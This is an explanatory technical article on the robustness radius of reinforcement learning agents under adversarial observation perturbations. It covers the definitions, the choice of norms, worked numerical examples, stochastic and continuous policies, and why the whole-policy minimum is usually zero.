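# The robustness radius of reinforcement learning agents under evasion attacks

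## Agents, policies and attacks at test time

The robustness radius of a reinforcement learning agent is the size of the smallest change to the agent's observation that changes its action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most current agents choose actions with a neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to the network's input can change its output. Someone who can tamper with a camera image or a sensor reading may therefore make a competent agent act badly without altering the agent itself. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, defined the radius for agents to measure how much tampering this takes.

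### The decision process and the policy

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

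One example is CartPole, a simulated task that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a straight track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or pushing it right. The laws of motion determine the transitions between states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up.

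A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. "Push right if the pole leans right, otherwise push left" is a crude but complete policy for this task. It is deterministic because each state leads to exactly one action. A stochastic policy instead assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.9 to pushing right and 0.1 to pushing left, and the agent picks an action at random with those probabilities.

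The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a pole that falls after three rewarded steps yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and a pole that never falls yields 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Experimenters often report the undiscounted sum of rewards when they test the trained policy.

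In CartPole the agent observes the whole state. Many real agents do not. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general model in which the agent receives only partial information. The definition of the robustness radius uses the simpler model, in which the agent observes the state unless someone interferes.

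### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack takes place at test time, after training has ended. The attacker alters what the agent observes but doesn't change its policy, so the agent behaves as well as before once the attack stops. A poisoning attack takes place during training. The attacker alters the data the agent learns from, such as the recorded states, actions or rewards. The agent therefore learns a different policy, and the damage remains after the attack ends.

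In the cart-pole task, an evasion attacker would shift the angle reading while a trained agent is balancing the pole. A poisoning attacker might falsify the rewards during training until the agent learns to push the cart the wrong way, and could then leave the sensor readings unchanged. Sun and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If someone adds an extra piece of cheese during training and removes it afterwards, the mouse still looks for it.

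*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, lists five targets for attackers: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The robustness radius concerns only attacks on observations at test time. For poisoning, Sun and colleagues defined a separate measure, the stability radius.

### A false observation of a true state

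In the usual model of evasion, the attacker changes the agent's observations but not the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write the true state as s and the false one as ν(s). The agent chooses its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the environment transitions from s. They give the example of a car that receives the wrong position from its satellite navigation. The car plans a route that would be safe from the reported position and drives into a wall.

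The same happens on a smaller scale with the pole. Suppose it leans 0.02 radians to the right and the attacker shifts the reading by 0.03, so that the agent observes a lean of 0.01 to the left. Under the crude policy above, the agent pushes left. The cart moves out from under a pole that is leaning right, and the pole tips further. The next true state follows from the real angle and the wrong push, so the false reading affects it only through that push.

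As Schott and colleagues point out, a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. An evader can therefore influence what happens only through the agent's actions, which is the reason for measuring robustness there.

Once an attack changes an agent's action, the harm can be disproportionate. One wrong action moves the agent to a different state, and Sun and colleagues point out that the agent may be unable to recover from it. In image classification, a doctored test image causes at most one wrong label, because the test cases are independent.

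Zhang and colleagues distinguish their model from settings where the agent observes the true state but the environment differs from the one it trained in, such as when the real pole is heavier than the simulated one or another player moves the pieces. They also limit the attacker to a set B(s) of permitted false observations around each true state s. Without some limit, the attacker could replace any observation with any other, and no agent whose actions depend on its observations would be safe.

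### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning a list of changes into a single number. Three norms are common in this field, and the table applies each to two perturbations of the four CartPole numbers. One shifts every number by 0.02, and the other shifts only the angle, by 0.04.

| Norm | How to compute it | Every number shifted by 0.02 | Angle alone shifted by 0.04 |
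|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Add up the absolute changes | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them up, take the square root | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest absolute change | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The ball of radius ε around a state s contains every point whose distance from s, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε must choose a false observation from that ball. The meaning of a budget or a radius therefore depends on the norm. With ε = 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may shift all four numbers by 0.02 but may not shift the angle by 0.04. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ1 norm, the attacker may shift the angle alone by 0.04 but may not shift all four numbers by 0.02, because those shifts add up to 0.08.

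The difference is much larger on images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents whose input was four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change every value by 0.001, but storing the image in the ordinary 8-bit format erases a change that small. Under an ℓ1 limit, the same total change is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues found that the best use of an ℓ1 budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

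The choice of norm is a matter of judgement. According to *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2025), researchers commonly use ℓ∞ for image tasks and often prefer ℓ2 when the observation consists of physical quantities. These quantities can have different units. The CartPole state, for example, mixes metres with radians, and a norm treats 0.02 of one as equal to 0.02 of the other. Rescaling the inputs also changes the size of every perturbation.

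These norms measure changes to the policy's input. For a stochastic policy, we also need to measure changes in its output, because the agent may happen to choose the same action even though its action probabilities have shifted. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Suppose the agent pushes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 at the true state, and the false observation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no action. For a deterministic policy it is always 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the action changed.

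### Why one would want the smallest perturbation

Huang and colleagues were among the first to show that evasion works on trained agents. They attacked agents for four Atari games and found that in many cases an ℓ∞ change of 0.001 cut performance by half or more. Kos and Song independently reached a similar conclusion in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017). In most tests since then, researchers have chosen an attack and a budget, run the agent, and reported the score it still achieves.

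Such a score depends heavily on the attack. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran three attacks on one undefended agent in LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight numbers in the observation. They combined the returns over budgets up to 0.05 and divided by the return without an attack. The agent kept 0.967 of its performance under an attack that computes its perturbation in a single step, 0.802 under one that concentrates on a few of the eight numbers, and 0.590 under one that refines the perturbation over several steps. The single-step result alone would make the agent look nearly immune. However, the multi-step attack is not always the stronger of the two. Another LunarLander agent, trained with a different algorithm, kept 0.793 under the single-step attack and 0.848 under the multi-step one.

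Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found the same problem among stronger attacks, in which the attacker trains its own program against the agent. They tried 432 combinations of settings for one such attack against six kinds of defended agent and picked out the most damaging 5% for each. The selections overlapped little between defences, so an agent can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attack to it. The researchers then tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, whereas earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200.

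The results also give an idea of how vulnerable current agents are. On a simulated running task, agents trained with one published defence scored 5,666 undisturbed and −89 under the strongest attack. Agents trained with Andam and colleagues' own method fell only from 4,781 to 4,111 on that task, but lost more than half their score on a walking task. The tests used small networks on three simulated tasks, and left out a smoothing term that earlier work had added to several of the competing methods, so the original form of the published defence may do better than −89. The general pattern predates this study, however. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also describes earlier defences that proved "not robust enough against stronger attacks".

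The size of the smallest successful perturbation would not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the method of attack. An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.03 shows that the smallest successful change is at most 0.03, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A proof that no change below 0.03 alters the action would rule out every attack smaller than that, including those that nobody has invented yet.

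Such a number, however, measures changes in actions, not in reward. When the pole is almost upright, a push in either direction may work, so an attacker who changes the push gains very little. A score measures reward but doesn't show whether the actions changed. On a simulated motorway, one of Mohan and colleagues' agents kept 1.000 of its performance under all three attacks. The attacks may never have changed its actions, or they may have changed them without affecting the return.

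The measure comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to inputs such as images. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018; first released in 2017) defined the robustness radius of a classifier at an input as the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. Its appeal is that no adversarial example can be found within that distance by "any attack method". Sun and colleagues, who credit this definition, treated a policy as a classifier that assigns actions to states. They also extended the measure to stochastic policies, which have no single label to change.

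## The robustness radius at a single state

### The definition for a deterministic policy

Sun and colleagues first define the radius for a deterministic policy at one state. In slightly plainer notation, their Definition 4 is:

ρ(π, s) = inf { ε : some š in S ∩ B_ε(s) has π(š) ≠ π(s) }

Here š is the false observation, B_ε(s) is the ball of radius ε around the true state s, and S is the set of all states. While ε is small, the policy chooses the same action everywhere in the ball. As ε grows, the ball eventually reaches a state where the policy chooses a different action, and the robustness radius is the value of ε at which this first happens.

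The condition π(š) ≠ π(s) covers any change of action, whether the new action is worse, better or equally good. The intersection S ∩ B_ε(s) restricts the attacker to false observations that are states of the environment. This restriction matters little when the observation is a few sensor readings, but a great deal when it is an image.

The infimum, written "inf", is the largest number that no member of a set falls below. Unlike a minimum, it need not belong to the set. Suppose the policy switches actions at a distance of 0.169. If the point at exactly that distance already has the new action, the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.169. If that point still has the old action, a perturbation of size 0.169 fails but slightly larger ones succeed, so there is no smallest successful perturbation. The infimum is 0.169 in both cases. If the radius is ρ, then no perturbation smaller than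 ρ succeeds, but one of exactly that size might.

The definition has the same form as Definition 2.1 of Wang and colleagues:

| | Classifier | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x, from the instance space X | s, from the state space S |
| Output | label f(x) | action π(s) |
| Radius | inf { r : some x′ in X ∩ B(x, r) has f(x′) ≠ f(x) } | inf { ε : some š in S ∩ B_ε(s) has π(š) ≠ π(s) } |

Wang and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the application, but use the Euclidean distance in their proofs. Sun and colleagues don't fix a norm either. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the ℓ∞ norm and defines the same quantity, which it calls the "robust radius", as the infimum of the distances ‖s′ − s‖∞ over all states s′ where the policy chooses a different action.

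The edge also matters in their paper, which lets the attacker use perturbations up to and including ε and states that the policy resists all of them if its radius is at least ε. This is false when the radius is exactly ε and the policy chooses a different action at the point at that distance. The optimisation problem they then solve avoids this by requiring the radius to be strictly greater than ε.

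### Two actions and a straight boundary

A small example shows how to calculate the radius. An agent observes two numbers, an angle x in radians and a position y in metres. It computes the difference between the scores of two actions, g = 3x + 4y + b, where b = −0.253. It takes action 1 if g is above 0 and action 2 otherwise. The true state is x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, so g = 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.253 = 0.847 and the agent takes action 1.

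The states with g = 0 form a straight line, the decision boundary, and the radius is the distance from the true state to that line. To reach it, the attacker must lower g by 0.847. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can lower both numbers by ε, which lowers g by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. With an ℓ1 budget, the two changes must add up to at most ε, so the attacker does best to change only y, where each unit lowers g by 4 instead of 3. With an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is at right angles to the boundary, and g falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of budget.

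| Norm | Fall in g per unit of budget | Radius | Nearest state (x, y) with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.847 / 4 = 0.212 | (0.100, −0.012) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.847 / 5 = 0.169 | (−0.002, 0.064) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 0.847 / 7 = 0.121 | (−0.021, 0.079) |

The numbers 4, 5 and 7 are the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the coefficients (3, 4). The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The distance to a flat boundary is the size of g divided by the coefficients' norm, using the dual of the norm that measures the distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives this rule for every ℓp norm, with a formula for the nearest point on the boundary. With more than two actions whose scores have this form, the agent's current action has a boundary with each rival, and the radius is the distance to the closest boundary.

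In this example the largest radius is less than twice the smallest, but the ratio can grow with the number of inputs. If g depends equally on all 28,224 brightness values of an Atari observation, the ℓ1 radius is 28,224 times the ℓ∞ radius.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii also depend on the choice of axes. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, point out that rotating the axes leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes the others. If we rotate the axes in the example until one points straight at the boundary, the coefficients become (5, 0) and the radius is 0.169 in all three norms. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.121 before the rotation, even though the policy is the same.

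Units have an even larger effect. Suppose the agent receives y in centimetres instead of metres. The same policy is now g = 3x + 0.04y + b, so the ℓ2 radius becomes 0.847 / √(3² + 0.04²) = 0.282, and the ℓ∞ radius becomes 0.847 / 3.04 = 0.279. The smallest change that switches the action used to be mainly in y but is now almost entirely in x, because a change of 0.28 in y is only 0.28 centimetres.

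A common remedy is to divide each input by its typical spread before applying the norm. Zhang and colleagues measure budgets on normalised states in their simulated robot tasks, as do Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*. If x typically varies by 0.1 radians and y by 0.5 metres, the normalised coefficients are 0.3 and 2, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.847 / 2.3 = 0.368. If y is measured in centimetres instead, its typical variation is 50 and its coefficient is 0.04. Their product is still 2, so the radius stays the same. However, the spread is calculated from the states an agent visits, so the radii of two agents that visited different states are in different units and are not directly comparable.

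The radius also measures robustness in the worst direction, which random noise rarely takes. Franceschi and colleagues showed that, for a typical linear classifier with d inputs, random noise in the ℓ2 norm has to be about √d times the distance to the boundary to have a given small chance of changing the label. For 28,224 inputs, √d is 168. The result holds only up to constant factors. They extended it to classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the data and found that it predicted the behaviour of image classifiers well. An agent with a tiny radius may therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise.

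### Ties, constant policies and harmless switches

Some states and policies have a radius of 0 or infinity. At a state on the boundary, where g = 0, the agent takes action 2, but any increase in g, however small, changes this to action 1. The radius is therefore 0, even though a perturbation of size 0 doesn't change the action. States close to the boundary have a radius close to 0, and a single such state is enough to make the minimum over all states close to 0.

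At the other extreme, a policy that always pushes the cart to the right has an infinite radius. No false observation changes its action, so the set of successful budgets is empty, and the infimum of an empty set is infinity by convention. Franceschi and colleagues likewise set their measure for random noise to infinity when no amount of noise changes the label. The policy has the best possible radius even though the pole soon falls over. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the constant classifier as an example of one that is robust but makes many mistakes.

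A policy can also be constant even though its formula depends on the state. Suppose b is 6 in the example, and every state lies within a Euclidean distance of 1 from the origin. The sum 3x + 4y is then at least −5, so g is at least 1 and the agent always takes action 1. No state lies on or beyond the line g = 0, so the radius is infinite at every state.

Conversely, a good classifier can have a tiny radius. Wang and colleagues studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by copying the labels of the most similar training examples. In regions where the correct label is partly random, similar inputs often have different labels. If the classifier uses a fixed number of neighbours, its radius in these regions shrinks towards 0 as the training set grows, although its accuracy may stay quite high.

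The radius therefore does not measure quality. For classifiers, Wang and colleagues combine it with accuracy in a measure they call astuteness, which is the share of inputs that receive the correct label and have a radius of at least r. Astuteness has no equally simple counterpart for agents, because a policy usually has no list of correct actions to check against.

Switches between equally good actions also count. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally quickly on the left or the right. If its scores for the two routes are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation changes the route, so the radius is close to 0 even though the change achieves nothing for the attacker. In another state, the robot might need to brake for one observation and accelerate for a nearby one, and the same tiny radius would be alarming.

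*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a different local radius, based on the Q-value, which is the return an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Within this radius, a perturbation does not reduce the expected Q-value that the optimal policy obtains. The paper's training method is designed to enlarge the radius by widening the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. This suits states where one action is clearly better, but when two actions are equally good, forcing a gap between their Q-values would misrepresent the task.

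### Which false observations count

The restriction to S cannot reduce the radius, because it only removes options from the attacker. Suppose, for instance, that x and y in the original example can take only multiples of 0.1. The boundary is still 0.121 away in the ℓ∞ norm, but no allowed state lies at that distance. Lowering both numbers by one step leaves g at 0.147, so the agent still takes action 1. Lowering x by one step and y by two brings g to −0.253, and the action changes.

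| Norm | Radius if every point is a state | Radius on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.212 | 0.300 |
| ℓ2 | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.121 | 0.200 |

On this grid the radius is at least 0.1, the distance to the nearest other state, so even a state with a perfect tie has a positive radius. A coarser grid gives a higher minimum, so an agent can have a large radius simply because its sensor readings come in large steps.

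Programmers often represent a categorical state such as "the agent is in room 3 of 5" as a list of five numbers in which the third is 1 and the rest are 0. Any two different lists of this kind are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so if they are the only states, every policy that uses more than one action has a radius of exactly 1 in every room. But the policy network also accepts a list with 0.6 in the third place and 0.4 in the fourth, and an attacker who can enter such values may need a much smaller change.

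Images raise the same problem on a larger scale. A state of Pong corresponds to an image that the game can draw, with one ball, two paddles and a score. An attacker who makes thousands of pixels slightly brighter or darker produces an image the game never draws. Under a literal reading of the definition, this image is not in S, so it does not count. The fake ball from Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack does not count either, because Pong has only one ball.

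Excluding these attacks would make the radius misleadingly large. Two genuine frames of Pong usually differ because something has moved, which changes some pixel by much of the contrast between the object and the background. That is a large distance in the ℓ∞ norm, so the radius could be hundreds of times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used to cut the performance of many of their agents.

Other researchers define the permitted false observations differently. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues limit the permitted set B(s) to states, usually "neighboring" ones, so that the false observation is still meaningful. In their Atari experiments, they add noise of up to 1/255 to each pixel, even if the game could not have produced the resulting image. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* defines a state space for the environment and a separate observation space for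 what the agent receives, and the attacker chooses from the observation space.

That separation is the better choice for the radius too. The policy network produces an action for any image of the right size, whether or not it corresponds to a state. S in Definition 4 should therefore contain every input the attacker can deliver, such as all images with brightness values from 0 to 1. The literal reading makes sense only if something checks each observation and rejects those the environment could not have produced.

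### Stochastic policies and the tolerance δ

Almost any perturbation shifts the probabilities of a stochastic policy a little. Sun and colleagues therefore add a tolerance δ between 0 and 1 and count only shifts larger than that:

ρ(π, s)_δ = inf { ε : some š in S ∩ B_ε(s) has d(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|š)) > δ }

The distance d can be any measure of distance between two probability distributions. Total variation distance is the natural first choice because it also ranges from 0 to 1.

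Suppose the agent in the example now picks action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the sigmoid of g. At the true state g is 0.847, so the probability is 0.7. With two actions, the total variation distance is the size of the change in this probability. For δ = 0.1, the attacker has to push it below 0.6 or above 0.8. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to g = 0.405, a fall of 0.442, and 0.8 corresponds to g = 1.386, a rise of 0.539. The fall is the smaller change, so the ℓ2 radius is 0.442 / 5 = 0.088. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.063 and the ℓ1 radius is 0.110.

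Sun and colleagues describe this radius as the smallest perturbation that makes the action distribution disagree with the original "with probability more than δ". This description fits if both actions are drawn using the same random number between 0 and 1. The agent then takes action 1 when the number is below 0.7 without the attack, and when it is below 0.6 under the attack. The actions differ only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens with probability 0.1, the total variation distance. The description doesn't fit independent draws, because two independent draws from the unperturbed 0.7 and 0.3 policy already disagree 42% of the time.

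The slope of the sigmoid also gives a lower bound on the radius. It is never more than 1/4, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes the probability by at most 5ε/4. A shift of 0.1 therefore needs a perturbation of at least 0.08, which is close to the exact 0.088. Pedley and colleagues use the same factor of 1/4 for policies with discrete actions. This factor is correct for changes in the score difference g, but if a network outputs a separate score for each of the two actions and we measure the Euclidean size of the change in both scores, the factor has to be √2/4, or about 0.35. Their bound appears to use 1/4 with this second measure.

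The radius depends strongly on δ, but less so as the policy gets closer to deterministic. The table gives ℓ2 radii for the policy above, for one that uses the sigmoid of 10g and takes action 1 with probability 0.9998, and for the deterministic policy.

| δ | Sigmoid of g | Sigmoid of 10g | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
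| 0.9 | infinite | 0.213 | 0.169 |

The first policy has an infinite radius for δ = 0.9 because its probability of 0.7 can fall by at most 0.7 and rise by at most 0.3. An agent that chooses between its two actions with equal probability in every state has an infinite radius for every δ because, like an agent that always pushes right, it follows a policy that doesn't depend on the state.

The last column is constant because the total variation distance for a deterministic policy is always 0 or 1. Every δ lies between these two values, so the distance exceeds δ exactly when the action changes. With discrete actions and total variation distance, the second form of Definition 4 therefore includes the first.

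### The choice of distance between distributions

The same δ can give a very different radius under a different distance. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appears in many training methods because it is easy to compute. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second, weighted by the first distribution. For the distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.022, while the total variation distance is 0.1.

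For the sigmoid policy with δ = 0.1, the ℓ2 radius is 0.186 with KL divergence and 0.088 with total variation. The KL radius exceeds 0.169, the distance at which action 2 becomes the more likely action, so an attacker could reverse the agent's preference while staying within that radius. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes the radius to 0.181.

Definition 4 limits δ to values below 1. That range suits total variation distance, but there is no particular reason to use it for KL divergence, which is unbounded. The reward guarantee that Sun and colleagues attach to the radius also depends on total variation distance, because it rests on a theorem of Zhang and colleagues about that distance. A radius based on KL divergence must first be converted using Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Keeping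 the KL divergence within 0.02 therefore keeps the total variation distance within 0.1. For the sigmoid policy, this gives a radius of 0.085, just below the exact total variation radius of 0.088.

### Continuous actions

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push. Suppose the agent in the example pushes the cart with a force of g newtons. At the true state the force is 0.847 newtons, and a tiny change in y makes it 0.8471. The action has changed, so the radius is 0. The radius is 0 at every other state too, so it doesn't measure how robust the agent is.

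The exception is a locally constant policy. If the motor can push with at most 1 newton and the policy computes g = 2, small perturbations leave the force at its limit. The attacker has to lower g by 1 before the force starts to fall, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 1/5 = 0.2.

In other cases we need to set a tolerance on the action itself, for example by counting only changes in force of more than 0.1 newtons. The ℓ2 radius is then 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. We have to choose the tolerance using knowledge of the task, since a change of 0.1 newtons may be negligible for a heavy cart but serious for a surgical tool.

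Total variation distance can't provide this tolerance for deterministic policies, because it is 1 whenever two policies choose different forces, however close the forces are. Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" in this case. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action, so that nearby actions produce overlapping distributions and the distance grows gradually as the actions move apart.

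Other agents are stochastic from the start and draw each action from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the state. If the standard deviation σ is the same in every state, a false observation can shift the mean but not change the shape of the distribution. The total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions can then be calculated from σ and the shift in the mean, d.

To derive it, we can use an equivalent definition that Pedley and colleagues give. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of actions. Two bell curves of equal width cross halfway between their means. The largest difference comes from taking all actions on one side of the crossing. The crossing lies d/2 from each mean, or d/(2σ) standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls less than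 z standard deviations above its mean, then:

TV = Φ(d/2σ) − Φ(−d/2σ) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

Near z = 0, Φ(z) is approximately ½ + z/√(2π). For small shifts the distance is therefore about d/(σ√(2π)), or 0.40 d/σ.

Theorem 6 of Zhang and colleagues gives √(2/π) · d/σ, or 0.80 d/σ, which is twice as much because the proof omits a factor of one half. They set the total variation distance equal to the whole area between the two curves, whereas the usual definition takes half of it. Their Theorem 5, which links the distance to lost reward, uses the usual definition, so the paper contains two conventions. When the means are four standard deviations apart, the exact formula in the proof of Theorem 6 gives 1.91, but a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. With the half restored, the formula gives 0.95.

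Other papers support the smaller constant. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017), which covers statistics with corrupted data, also gives about d/√(2π) for small shifts when σ is 1. Pedley and colleagues use 1/√(2πλ), where λ is the smallest variance of the action in any direction. When the noise is the same in every direction, λ is σ² and the constant is again 1/(σ√(2π)).

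The error has little effect on the training method of Zhang and colleagues, because the method multiplies this term by an adjustable weight, but it matters more for a radius. Suppose the agent pushes with an average force of g newtons, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The table compares the exact ℓ2 radius with the radii from two bounds on the total variation distance.

| Total variation distance | Shift in mean force for δ = 0.1 | ℓ2 radius |
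|---|---|---|
| Exact: 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 | 0.126 N | 0.025 |
| Pinsker's inequality: at most d/(2σ) | 0.100 N | 0.020 |
| Theorem 6 as printed: 0.80 d/σ | 0.063 N | 0.013 |

The constant in Theorem 6 is conservative. It halves the radius, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate the agent's robustness.

The exact formula requires σ to stay the same, so it doesn't apply if the false observation also changes the amount of noise. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) reports that no closed formula is known for Gaussians in general, and gives upper and lower bounds that differ by a constant factor.

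In the Gaussian example, the radius is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 newton doubles the radius from 0.025 to 0.050. As σ approaches 0, so does the radius, whereas the radius of the two-action policy approached 0.169 as that policy became more deterministic. An agent with continuous actions can therefore increase its δ-radius by acting more randomly, even if its average response to each observation stays the same.

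## The robustness radius of a whole policy

An agent passes through many states, and an attacker can wait for the weakest one. Sun and colleagues therefore extend the radius from a single state to a whole policy. Their Definition 5 gives the radius of a policy π in a Markov decision process M as

ρ(π, M) = min { ρ(π, s) : s in S }

They introduce this formula as the "maximal robustness radius of all states", although it takes the minimum. They do mean the minimum, since their first remark on the definition is that a deterministic policy is robust against every perturbation smaller than ρ(π, M). Suppose a policy has a radius of 0.3 at one state and 0.05 at another. A perturbation of 0.1 can change the action at the second state, so the remark is false if ρ(π, M) is 0.3 and true if it is 0.05. They may have written "maximal" because the minimum is also the largest budget that is safe in every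 state.

### Why the minimum is usually zero

The main objection to Definition 5 is that nearly every useful policy gets the same score. The argument runs as follows.

1. The states form a connected continuum, so it is possible to move from any state to any other without a jump and without leaving S.
2. The policy is deterministic and chooses from a finite list of actions.
3. It uses at least two of them, so it takes action 1 at some state and a different action at another.
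4. On the way from one of these states to the other, the action must change somewhere. There are states on either side of the change that are as close together as we like.
5. The radius at a state is never more than the distance to a state with a different action. Some states therefore have radii as close to 0 as we like, and the minimum is 0.

Repeated halving illustrates the fourth step in the running example, where the agent takes action 1 if g = 3x + 4y − 0.253 is above 0. The agent takes action 1 at (0.1, 0.2) and action 2 at (0.1, −0.1), which are 0.3 apart. At the midpoint, (0.1, 0.05), g is 0.247 and the agent takes action 1, so the action changes between the midpoint and (0.1, −0.1). After ten halvings, the two states are about 0.0003 apart. They converge to (0.1, −0.01175), which lies on the decision boundary and has a radius of 0. The choice of norm doesn't matter, because distances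 that shrink to 0 in one norm do so in the others.

With continuous actions, the radius is usually 0 at every state anyway.

Wang and colleagues made this point about classifiers when they introduced the radius, noting that only a constant classifier has a radius above some positive bound everywhere. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this for all classifiers with real-valued inputs and illustrates it with a classifier that has one input and switches labels at 0.6946. The nearest training example is at 0.7, so a test on the training data alone would find the classifier robust to changes of up to 0.0054. At 0.6946 itself, the classifier is not robust to any change.

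The argument shows that the radius cannot be positive at every state, but it could still be positive at every state an agent visits. For example, a proof that the label stays the same within 0.005 of the input 0.7 is correct whatever the label is at 0.6946. They therefore go too far in concluding that attempts to certify robustness are futile.

But the objection is serious for Definition 5. A carefully trained agent and a reckless one both get a radius of 0, while an agent that always pushes right gets infinity. At a radius of 0, the guarantee in the first remark is vacuously true, because no perturbation is smaller than 0. The objection also implies that when the states are connected, only a constant policy can have a radius above ε at every state, as Nie and colleagues require.

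### Where the minimum is above zero

The argument fails if the states are discrete, because no radius can be smaller than the spacing between them. But if the states form a full grid, the whole-policy radius still doesn't distinguish one non-constant policy from another. On a grid with steps of 0.1, any path that moves one step at a time from a state with action 1 to a state with action 2 includes a step where the action changes. The states before and after that step are 0.1 apart, so every non-constant policy has a whole-policy radius of exactly 0.1. Similarly, if every possible 8-bit image counts as a state, every non-constant policy has a whole-policy radius of exactly 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

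The smallest radius over the reachable states becomes informative when those states fall into separate groups. Suppose a controller reads the position of a valve that is always either nearly closed (a reading between 0 and 0.2) or nearly open (between 0.8 and 1). The controller takes a different action in each case, and the attacker can send any reading between 0 and 1. If the controller switches actions at 0.5, the smallest radius is 0.3. If it switches at 0.3, the smallest radius is 0.1. The minimum correctly ranks the first controller above the second.

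This works only if we distinguish the true states from the false observations, but Definition 5 uses the same set S for both. If S contains only the genuine readings, the nearest reading with a different action is 0.6 away for both controllers, so this distance no longer distinguishes them.

No other switching point would give the valve controller a robustness radius of more than 0.3. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) includes a lemma that explains why. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, and no perturbation up to ε changes either label, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. The smallest radius is therefore at most half the distance between them.

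In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) create gaps in a classifier's training data by deleting the fewest examples needed to leave those with different labels at least 2r apart. But inputs similar to the deleted examples can still turn up later. An agent has to act in whatever states it reaches, including the upright position that a pole passes through when it swings from one side to the other.

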